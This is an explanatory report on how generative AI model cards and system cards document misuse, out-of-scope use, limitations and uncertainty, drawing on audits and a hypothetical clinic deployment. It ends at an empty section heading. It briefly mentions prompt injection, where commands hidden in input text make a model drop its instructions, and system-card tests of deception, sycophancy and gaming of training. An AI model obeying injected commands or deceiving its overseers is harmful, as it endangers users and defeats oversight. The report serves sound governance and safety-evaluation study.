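# Misuse, out-of-scope use and uncertainty in the documentation of generative AI models: what is left out and why

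## What model documentation is and which parts of it bear on a decision

Model documentation is the written material that developers publish with an AI model so that other people can judge what it does and whether to use it. For generative models, which produce text, images, sound or computer code, it usually explains how the developers built the model, how well it did on standard tests (benchmarks), what it is for and where it falls short. This information is rarely all in one document. A single release may come with a model card, a system card, a technical report, a README file, a licence and an acceptable use policy, and a reader who wants to know one thing, such as whether the model can handle Portuguese, may have to look through all of them.

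### What comes with a release

The most common of these documents is the model card, which describes in a structured form what a model is, what it is for, how its developers tested it and where it falls short. On Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, the card is also the README, the file that traditionally explains how to install and run a piece of software. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a developer writes one text file with machine-readable data at the top (language, licence, training datasets, the model it derives from), and the site displays the file as the model's page. So a few lines of installation notes can pass for a model card. Hugging Face encourages developers to write much more, but it acknowledges in its developer course that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

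Large laboratories often publish a system card for their flagship models, a longer document that covers the model together with its safeguards and safety tests. The argument for this wider scope is that a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. OpenAI told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse all change what a system does in the world, an argument quoted in the agency's *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a description of the model alone would not show how the two products differ. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), however, most system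 cards concentrate on the model and leave out controls such as logins, activity logs and limits on how many requests a user can make.

Technical reports are written for researchers. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that the reports for GPT-4 and Llama 2 can run past 50 dense pages, and a person who only wants to deploy the model may get little from them.

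An acceptable use policy lists what users must not do with a model, and a licence sets the legal terms on which they may use it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, stress that both are distinct from the model card, whose purpose is to inform. A reader can learn from a policy that the developer forbids harassment, but not how readily the model would write a harassing message. Readers of the model card also may not find the policy. Chae and colleagues note that Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not refer to it. Most Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not legally allow restrictions on what the model is used for.

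### The 2019 proposal

The model card began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and developers still often cite it as the pattern for their own cards. They objected that people discovered the faults of commercial systems only after release, when the faults had already harmed those affected. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, supplied datasheets showing how a part behaved under different test conditions.

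The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section should also list out-of-scope uses, which are related tasks that users could easily mistake for ones the model was designed to do. The idea came partly from warning labels on food and toys, and the sample wording is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

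In the factors section, Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list two kinds of factors. Relevant factors are those that could foreseeably change performance, such as a person's age, the camera or the lighting. Evaluation factors are those the developers report results for. Developers should explain any differences between the two lists. In the metrics section, under "approaches to uncertainty and variability", they give a standard deviation or a confidence interval (a range that, over repeated tests, would usually contain the true value) and explain how they got it, for instance by averaging five runs. Under caveats, they name any relevant groups missing from the test data. If developers cannot work out who might be harmed or how badly, Mitchell and colleagues want them to write down that they considered the risks and that these "remain unknown".

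Two example cards by Mitchell and colleagues show how much fits on about a page. For a smile detector that they tested on photographs of celebrities, they gave error rates by age and gender with 95% confidence intervals, and reported that it too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. They ruled out using it for emotion detection, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged appearance, not feeling. They stated that they had not measured race or skin type. For a classifier that flags toxic comments, they ruled out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. They also compared two versions of the classifier and found that the earlier one did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

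Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones.

### From one task to any task

They also wrote that the framework could document any trained model. A developer can fill in the headings for any model, but both worked examples are models with one bounded task. A smile detector gives one of two answers, each right or wrong, so four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) cover all its results on a test set, and a developer can break those counts down by age or lighting. Nobody can list all the paragraphs a language model could write, and people disagree about which ones are bad on properties such as toxicity or bias.

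*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers of generative models, describes two further changes. Other people keep modifying a model after its release, and responsibility that once belonged to a single team is now spread across several organisations.

In its *Annotated Model Card Template*, Hugging Face tries to fit the old headings to the new situation by dividing the uses section into direct use (the model as it comes), downstream use (after further training, or inside a larger product) and out-of-scope use. The instructions for out-of-scope use ask developers to list how people may "foreseeably" misuse the model, and then explain misuse as use "in a way it will not work for". This conflates misuse with out-of-scope use, though the two need different remedies. Someone who misuses a model intends to cause harm or break the rules, and the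 model may work well for that purpose, whereas an out-of-scope use is often well meant but the model does not work well for the task.

Most of this activity concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. There are three main roles. A laboratory trains a base model at great expense. A fine-tuner trains it further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a task such as law or storytelling. A deployer puts the result to use with real people. One organisation can fill all three roles, but often they are filled by parties who don't know each other. They exchange the files on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a general software platform. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025.

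Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million of those models into family trees. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model. Five of these were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantized, meaning that their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. Laufer and colleagues found that with each generation, model cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, and the languages they list shift towards English alone.

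Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned variants were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. A deployer who reads only the base model's card may therefore be reading about a model that behaves quite differently from the one they are using. Reading only the fine-tuner's card isn't enough either, because safety behaviour may come from upstream models that the card doesn't name. Chae and colleagues call this the hidden heritage problem.

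### Which entries matter to a clinic

An item in a model's documentation is decision-critical for a careful reader if a different entry would change what that reader does.

For example, a clinic might want an open-weight language model to draft replies to its patients' messages. A nurse would review the drafts. Half the patients write in Spanish, and nobody on the staff has trained a model.

The clinic needs to know how the model has been abused. Suppose the developers report that testers got the model to drop its instructions by hiding commands in the text it was answering. Patients' messages could hide such commands too, so the clinic would not give the model access to medical records or to anything that can approve a prescription. The clinic also needs to know which uses the model is unfit for. If the developers rule out advice on doses, the clinic would send every message that mentions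 a dose straight to a person. Finally, it needs to know the operating conditions under which the model can be expected to behave as reported. If the developers got their safety results with a separate content filter running, the clinic has to install that filter or disregard the results.

Performance by language and patient group matters because an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that the card gives a serious error rate of 2%, and that nine in ten test messages were in English, with an error rate of 1%, and one in ten was in Spanish, with an error rate of 11%. At this clinic, where half the messages are in Spanish, the same model would make serious errors on 6% of them overall. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which gives results separately for each group or condition, would reveal the difference between the languages.

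The margin of error can matter as much. Even setting the language problem aside, if the 2% came from 4 errors in 200 test messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. A clinic that sends 300 replies a week could then expect between 2 and 15 bad drafts. One nurse can catch two, but fifteen may require a different way of working. If the developers had found 100 errors in 5,000 messages, the reported rate would still be 2%, but the clinic could plan for five to seven bad drafts a week.

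Other entries, such as the number of layers in the network, the carbon emissions from training and the score on competition mathematics, would not change what the clinic does. A fine-tuner, though, may need to know the architecture before anything else. The clinic does need one technical detail, which is how much memory the model requires, if patients' messages are to stay on its own computers.

A real clinic in this position might look at MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models that Google built on its general-purpose Gemma 3. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists a text-only version with 27 billion weights. Google states that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade", and InfoQ (2025) reports that Google does not intend it for direct clinical use without further validation and adaptation. According to The Decoder, the licence rules out direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory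 approval. These statements pass the test because a clinic that reads them knows it cannot start using the model without further checks. They do not specify how much validation would be enough, or whether a drafted reply about a repeat prescription counts as treatment.

### Three kinds of gap

The clinic will eventually look for an entry and not find what it needs. Perhaps nobody ran the test, or the developers ran it but didn't disclose the result, or the entry exists but is too general to act on. The right response depends on which of these has happened.

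If nobody has tested the model on Spanish messages, the clinic cannot get a figure by asking for one. It has to run its own trial or use the model only for English messages.

If the developers have a figure but did not publish it, the clinic can ask for it. Winecoff and Bogen stress that documentation and transparency are separate, because a company can keep thorough internal records and release none of them. Developers can also publish selectively. One developer told Tang and colleagues that some competitors published only the looser of two scores on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

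An entry that is too vague is the easiest to mistake for an answer. Chae and colleagues cite the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" as typical of safety sections that describe no test procedure, no observed failures and no conditions under which safety breaks down. Similarly, a clinic that reads "may be less accurate in languages other than English" cannot tell whether Spanish replies are slightly worse or unusable, because the sentence is boilerplate that would fit almost any language model.

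Readers cannot tell whether a blank in a model's documentation means that a test was never run or that its result was withheld. NTIA complained in 2024 that differences between documents made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". OpenAI at least stated in its technical report on GPT-4 that it was withholding details of the model's size, hardware and training method. Blanks are also more common in the sections the clinic most needs. Almost all the cards examined in *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) give intended uses, but fewer discuss limitations or inappropriate uses.

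A developer could resolve the ambiguity by answering a question already in the 2019 proposal about why relevant factors and evaluation factors differ. A one-line answer, such as "we had no labelled messages in Spanish", would be enough for the clinic to know to run its own trial.

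## How often these items appear in published documentation

Since 2022, researchers' estimates of the share of model cards that list unsuitable uses have ranged from about a third to about 60%. Their estimates for limitations have ranged from 17% to 39%. Much of the disagreement comes from which models they examined and what they counted as an entry.

### Two audits from 2022

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read 132 documents for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. Fifty were cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 24 came from GitHub projects that had adopted the model card, 28 came from companies, and 30 were ordinary README files from GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards. They turned the 2019 model card proposal into 22 yes/no questions, one of which was about situations in which people should not use the model.

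The researchers first tried to judge how well developers covered each topic, but the raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether the information was present. Even then, agreement was only moderate in the second round of trials (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers had to clarify the three questions that caused the most trouble.

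Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The exceptions were the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and the kind of input it was built for. Only 32% covered situations where people should not use the model. Thirty-five percent included some discussion of bias or ethics, but fewer than 10% included a concrete measurement, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed bias or ethics.

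A card could get a "yes" for very little information. One card introduced its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an early language model from Google). A reader can infer that the input should be Dutch, but not whether the model can handle tweets as well as news. Bhat and colleagues contrast this entry with the one in Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures. Nvidia's entry would help someone decide where to put a camera, because it lists conditions in which the model may fail: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and darkness.

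The audit was strict in that its raters did not usually follow links. Of the 132 documents, 45 pointed to an academic paper without summarising it, so some of the information counted as missing was in papers where a nurse or an office manager was unlikely to look.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied all 74,970 model repositories (each a folder of files for one model) that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111, or 43%, had a model card. To cover so many cards, they used software instead of close reading, searching for keywords that indicated each standard section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. A section on training appeared in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4%, and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Only about 7% of all models, including those without a card, had a limitations section.

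Limitations sections were more common among the most downloaded models. Of the top 100, 39.0% had one, but the share fell to 22.1% among the top 1,000.

Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in each section by topic. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model was built to do, and 8.1% described improper or out-of-scope uses. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the template text of two tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically, so a developer could have reported the carbon footprint without considering it.

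### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned, or absent. Out-of-scope use was present in roughly 60% of the cards, nearly double the share that Bhat and colleagues had found earlier. Bias and fairness were present in about 60%, and safety evaluation in about 65%.

Mamirov and colleagues nevertheless state that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", which is hard to reconcile with the rates they quote. Only the rate for interpretability (how far people can explain the model's inner workings) is below half, at about 20%. They may have meant only detailed entries. They report that developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth, so the share of cards with usable information on these topics must be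 well below the share that mention them.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers many more models and reports much lower figures. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's datasets, licence, known limits and so on. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies use such lists to trace faulty components. Few developers write one, so Erfan and colleagues generated them for the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool collects whatever it can find on a model's page and puts it into a standard form.

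The tool found a licence for 73% of the 97,940 models, a dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. It found no information on intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics for any of them.

Those zeros are almost certainly a fault in the tool. The card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, has a section on intended use, and the model is far too popular to have missed the cut-off of 100 downloads. The tool also filled in a field called "primary purpose" for 99.99% of the models, so some information about use may have ended up there. Erfan and colleagues concede that the tool's "extraction logic may influence which fields appear", but they still present the zeros as gaps in documentation. They checked 100 of the inventories by hand, but against the tool's own score reports rather than the original model cards, so the check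 could not have detected a field that the tool never fills.

If the tool missed intended uses, it may also have missed limitations and safety assessments, so those two figures are best treated as rough minimums. Comparisons between groups of models are more reliable, because the same tool processed all of them. Of the models whose developers had linked a research paper and declared a dataset, 49% had an entry for limitations, compared with 7% of those whose developers had done neither. Developers who document one thing seem more likely to document others.

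The newest count covers only 18 model cards. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models to find what distinguishes popular models from unpopular ones. None of their 31 features, which included card length and the number of code examples, captured warnings or limits. They noticed such text in many of the 18 popular cards they read, and a keyword search found a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of them.

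The two-thirds figure may overstate how many cards cover misuse or out-of-scope use, because a card with only an intended-use section would have counted. The sample also had only 18 cards, so even if it was perfectly random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. And it was probably not typical. Its median card had 1,038 words, more than twice the median for popular models in general (451 words when ranked by downloads, 483 by likes). Wu and colleagues warn against treating the sample as a complete account of how people write model cards.

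### Why the counts disagree

Evaluation results are a good test case because it is fairly obvious whether a card contains any. Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4% of cards, Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, and Erfan and colleagues found metrics in none. Developers may well have improved their documentation between 2022 and 2025, but no real change could explain all three figures.

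| Audit | Documents | Method | Results for limits and unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 132, mostly for popular or company models | People answered yes/no questions | Out-of-scope use 32% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, every one on Hugging Face in October 2022 | Keyword search for sections | Limitations 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied types | Rating as detailed, mentioned or absent | Out-of-scope use about 60% |
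| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Automatic extraction into a form | Limitations 16.7%, safety-risk assessment 9.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards | Keyword search | Intended use, limitations, risk or misuse 67% |

This is partly because software misses entries that a person would see. Mamirov and colleagues collected 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A keyword list is unlikely to cover all 97. Software can also overcount, because it may mistake a heading left over from a template for an entry even if the text below it is worthless.

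More popular models also tend to be better documented. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Jones and colleagues in which the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and the next 270, but all of these models were popular, and the samples of 20 and 30 cards, respectively, were too small to detect anything but a very large difference. An audit of famous models will therefore make documentation across the platform look better than it is, while an audit of the whole platform will include many models that hardly anyone uses. The popular models are probably the more relevant group for a clinic choosing a model.

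The figures for 2022 (17.4%) and 2026 (16.7%) are similar, but the two studies selected models differently, so the similarity doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Liang and colleagues counted only models with a card and included obscure ones. Erfan and colleagues left out obscure models but did not require a card, and they used a tool known to miss some cases.

Nobody has managed to measure the quality of these entries reliably at scale. Bhat and colleagues tried with human raters and gave up. Mamirov and colleagues separated detailed entries from mere mentions, but on just 100 cards. All larger studies record only whether an entry is present, so a boilerplate sentence counts the same as a detailed one.

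### Scores out of 100

Some researchers combine many items into a single score, which creates other problems. In a second part of their study, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models automatically, for less than $3 in total. For each item, a program searched the web for documentation, three language models labelled what it found as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label counted. The items had different weights, adding up to 100 points per model. Across the 50 models, developers lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

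These totals are hard to interpret without the weights. Each of the three items was worth 4 points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it, and 148 points is 74% of that maximum. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was worth only 2 points. If all 50 developers had omitted it, the loss would have been 100 points, still too few to reach the top three. Out-of-scope use was worth 3 points, for a maximum loss of 150.

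The 148 points also cannot be converted into a number of models. The total could come from 37 models with no entry or from a larger number with partial credit. Some of the 50 were vision models, and a test of deception may not make sense for a program that labels photographs.

The best-known score, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates companies on 100 yes/no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40.69 for 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. This edition, published in December 2025, is still the latest.

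The two editions measured different things, so the scores of 58 and 40.69 are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the remaining 36 by modifying, merging or splitting old ones. They also made several indicators stricter. Previously a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, whereas now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were also new to the 2025 edition. In 2024 all 14 companies sent in reports, often with information they had never published before. In 2025 only 7 did, and the researchers had to search public sources for the other 6.

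Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was one of the top scorers in both years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but also describes individual companies as significantly less transparent, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31. We can't tell how much of such a drop is due to the company and how much to the new criteria without rescoring the 2025 companies on the 2024 indicators.

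The overall score is a poor guide to the items that matter to the clinic. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, hardware, electricity and water. Others cover disclosure of an organisation chart, a list of government contracts or a roadmap for future models. A company could therefore lose dozens of points without leaving out anything that would change what the clinic does. Most companies publish results from risk evaluations, which the clinic would want, but Wan and colleagues complain that they seldom explain their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

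Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, among the best scores, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest. Mamirov and colleagues assigned 45 of their 100 points to safety evaluation and critical risks, the subjects that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on. Wan and colleagues spread their points over the whole business and assessed an earlier model, Grok 3. Both scores may be correct, but neither is a good basis for calling xAI transparent or opaque overall.

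A complete document does not prove that a model was well tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a single format for scattered test results, warns that its completeness scores measure how adequately someone reported an evaluation, not how thorough the evaluation was. A developer who ran one weak safety test and described it perfectly would score well. The paper calls exploiting this "safetywashing".

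### Long system cards and short model cards

The documents differ more than these scores show. Wu and colleagues found that the card for an unpopular model on Hugging Face is typically 230 to 240 words long, or about half a page. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 covers test attacks on the model by several outside organisations, tests of biological and cybersecurity risks, and evaluations of deception and sycophancy. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers risks from the model acting on its own, attempts to game its training, and the model's welfare. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents of five laboratories and found these two the most extensive on safety.

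Large companies also did best in 2022. In the audit by Bhat and colleagues, their cards had the highest rate of "yes" answers on 11 of the 22 questions, and cards from GitHub projects had the highest rate on another 8. Hugging Face cards did worse on most questions. Although Hugging Face called every README a model card, its cards contained on average about as much as GitHub READMEs that never mentioned model cards.

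Money and staff surely help developers disclose more, but they do not guarantee a high score. In the 2025 index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle, while IBM scored highest, with 95 points. Developers that release their models' weights are not reliably transparent in general. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The type of customer was a better predictor. The three top companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies of this type earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models.

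Long system cards also have gaps, but of a different kind, because laboratories emphasise different subjects. Meta's documents for Llama 4 focus on the environmental footprint and fine-tuning, while Google's for Gemini 3 focus on training data and architecture as well as safety. A reader who wants to compare two flagship models on the same risk may find a result for only one. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret, because a model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

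These items appear sporadically but not at random, because coverage depends heavily on who released the model and on which item is in question. An obscure model most likely has no limitations section, and quite possibly no model card. The documentation for one of the most downloaded open models has a reasonable chance of including some text on limits or unsuitable uses, although much of it may be too general to act on. A laboratory's flagship model will almost certainly come with results on dangerous capabilities, but with too little about the methods for anyone outside to check them.

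There is no percentage, even a disputed one, for two of the clinic's questions. Liang and colleagues noticed that developers tended to report one average for a whole test set, but they did not count how many reported results by group. None of these audits separately counts how many developers gave a margin of error.

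## Misuse: what developers say about harmful uses of their models

Misuse is deliberately using a model to cause harm or break its rules, for example by copying someone's voice to defraud their relatives. No developer can predict every misuse. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a developer could reasonably expect from ordinary or hostile human behaviour.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or from the system's interaction with other systems, whether or not those use AI.

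This definition does not mention intent, so it can cover a nurse who misunderstands what a system is for as well as a fraudster who knowingly abuses it. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) likewise uses "misuse case" for both malicious and accidental misuse. A clear warning in a model card may prevent the nurse's mistake, but it will not stop the fraudster.

Providers also have some influence over what counts as misuse, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by their instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A company that advertises a voice generator as able to imitate anyone would struggle to argue that imitating a celebrity was outside the generator's intended purpose.

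Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, says the Act requires providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which analyses the draft law, recommends that providers identify such misuse at the start of their risk assessment, but says they need not cover misuse that nobody could have foreseen. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse concerns AI systems, and Article 3 defines general-purpose models separately, so the definition applies more directly to a finished product than to model weights on Hugging Face.

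### A ban, an analysis and a test

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that can copy a voice from a short recording. The "Misuse" section of its model card is one sentence: "Do not use this model for fraud, impersonation or any illegal purpose."

This is a list of prohibited uses. Readers can learn from it what the developer objects to, and Wan and colleagues point out that such terms can help a developer in court. But readers can't learn from it how well the model copies voices, because the same list could apply to a model that does so badly or perfectly.

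An analysis of likely abuses would explain who might do what to whom. For instance, criminals could take a clip from social media, copy the voice and phone the speaker's parents to ask for money. They could also try to get past a bank's voice login.

Test results would show how much a voice-cloning model helps impersonators. In an invented example, developers copy the voices of 100 volunteers from ten-second clips, and the volunteers' relatives mistake 60 of the copies for the real person. A bank that reads only that impersonation is banned learns nothing it can use. An analysis of how the model could be misused would prompt the bank to check its voice login, and the test result might persuade it to switch the login off.

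Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern among large companies, which describe their safeguards in broad categories but do not publish evaluations of how well they work.

### Blank templates and copied warnings

For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) searched the 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, out-of-scope use, misuse, responsibility or safety. They found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out each risk and rewrite it as a short phrase. On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotations 90% of the time.

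Most of the 64,116 cards described no risks. On 52,983 of them, the developer had left the default template text, which asks for a description of the risks. Nearly 1,500 others lacked real content for other reasons, such as only referring to another card. Only 9,668 cards described any risks, about 2% of all the model cards on the platform.

Rao and colleagues also found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and that only 2,672 cards had distinct text. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several of the same researchers about a tool for drafting risk reports, uses the same snapshot, so its figures are not independent confirmation. It reports that 14% of model cards mention risks and that 96% of these copy their content from a small set of cards. This is misleading, because most of the 14% do not mention any risks, and most of the "copied" content is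 the blank template. Among the 9,668 cards that did describe risks, roughly 7,000, or 72%, repeated text from another card.

Some of this copying is sensible, because developers who fine-tune a model should pass on warnings about the weaknesses it inherits. Rao and colleagues suspect that many of the duplicates arose this way. But a copied warning cannot cover anything that the fine-tuning changed.

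The share of cards that describe risks has fallen steeply. In the October 2022 snapshot that Liang and colleagues used, 4,179 of 32,111 cards, or 13%, described risks. By July 2024 the number of such cards had more than doubled, but there were 14 times as many cards overall.

### Fraud and manipulation

Rao and colleagues sorted the 37,401 risks in these cards by type and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks taken from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database had 869 incidents by January 2025, mostly from news reports. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks in the cards, 17% of those in the repository and 22% of the incidents. Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44%) and about technical limits and failures (37%).

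Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of the incidents, or about 130 cases. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. The figures support this for developers, since malicious use of all kinds makes up only 4% of the risks described in their cards, and fraud cannot exceed that share. The evidence is weaker for researchers, because malicious use makes up 17% of the risks they describe, not far below the 22% in the incident database.

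The comparison is rough even for developers. The incident database covers AI of every kind, including a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray, while 62% of the models on Hugging Face are language models. Journalists may also report a deepfake scam more readily than a slow or invisible harm. Measuring misuse as a share of all risks can also understate how many cards mention it, because a developer who lists ten kinds of bias and one kind of scam has still warned readers about the scam. These problems could explain part of the gap between 4% and 22%, but probably not all of it.

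Many of the risks that developers describe are too vague to act on, such as "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". One risk in the catalogue, for a text-to-video model, is "outputs realistic faces", with no mention of who would use the faces or for what. A corresponding entry in the researchers' collection describes invented people who look real enough to appear on Facebook or Tinder. Rao and colleagues consider even this too broad, but a dating site could at least use it to decide what to look for.

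### Child safety in image and video generators

Some people use image generators to make sexual images of children, a form of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and any developer of such a model can now foresee this. In the first half of 2025, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* and examine what developers disclose about the problem.

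Of 14 widely used image and video generators checked, five had no public model card or system card: Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika, Luma and Runway's Gen 4.5. Of the nine with a card, only OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered children and abuse material. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general but not children. The other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, covered none of these subjects.

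Kale and colleagues caution that missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are missing. A company could run strict filters on every request without describing them publicly.

The law makes blanks in the documentation even harder to interpret. In the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material, even to find out whether a model can produce it. Developers therefore either test harmless stand-ins or don't test at all, and a blank could mean either. They could still report which stand-ins they tested and whether they searched the training data for abuse material. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to require developers to disclose that search.

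### Chemical and biological tests

Large laboratories publish much more about whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, although coverage varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, how testers drew out the model's full ability, how the model performed, what its performance was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion,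 based only on information in the report itself. STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (one set is for human graders and another for automatic grading), they compared the reports on 23. At least one report earned full credit on eight of these. The highest score was half credit on another eight, and no report earned any credit on the remaining seven.

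Each report scored below this combined result. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, even counting partial credit. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one of its tests. None of the three reports gave an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

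Omissions like these can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The choice of test version can also affect whether a newer model appears more capable than an older one. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. On a harder version, which the test's makers recommended after OpenAI published its report, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

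These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they probably make the industry of early 2025 look better than it was. They are also a poor guide to current system cards, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

### Does describing misuse help attackers?

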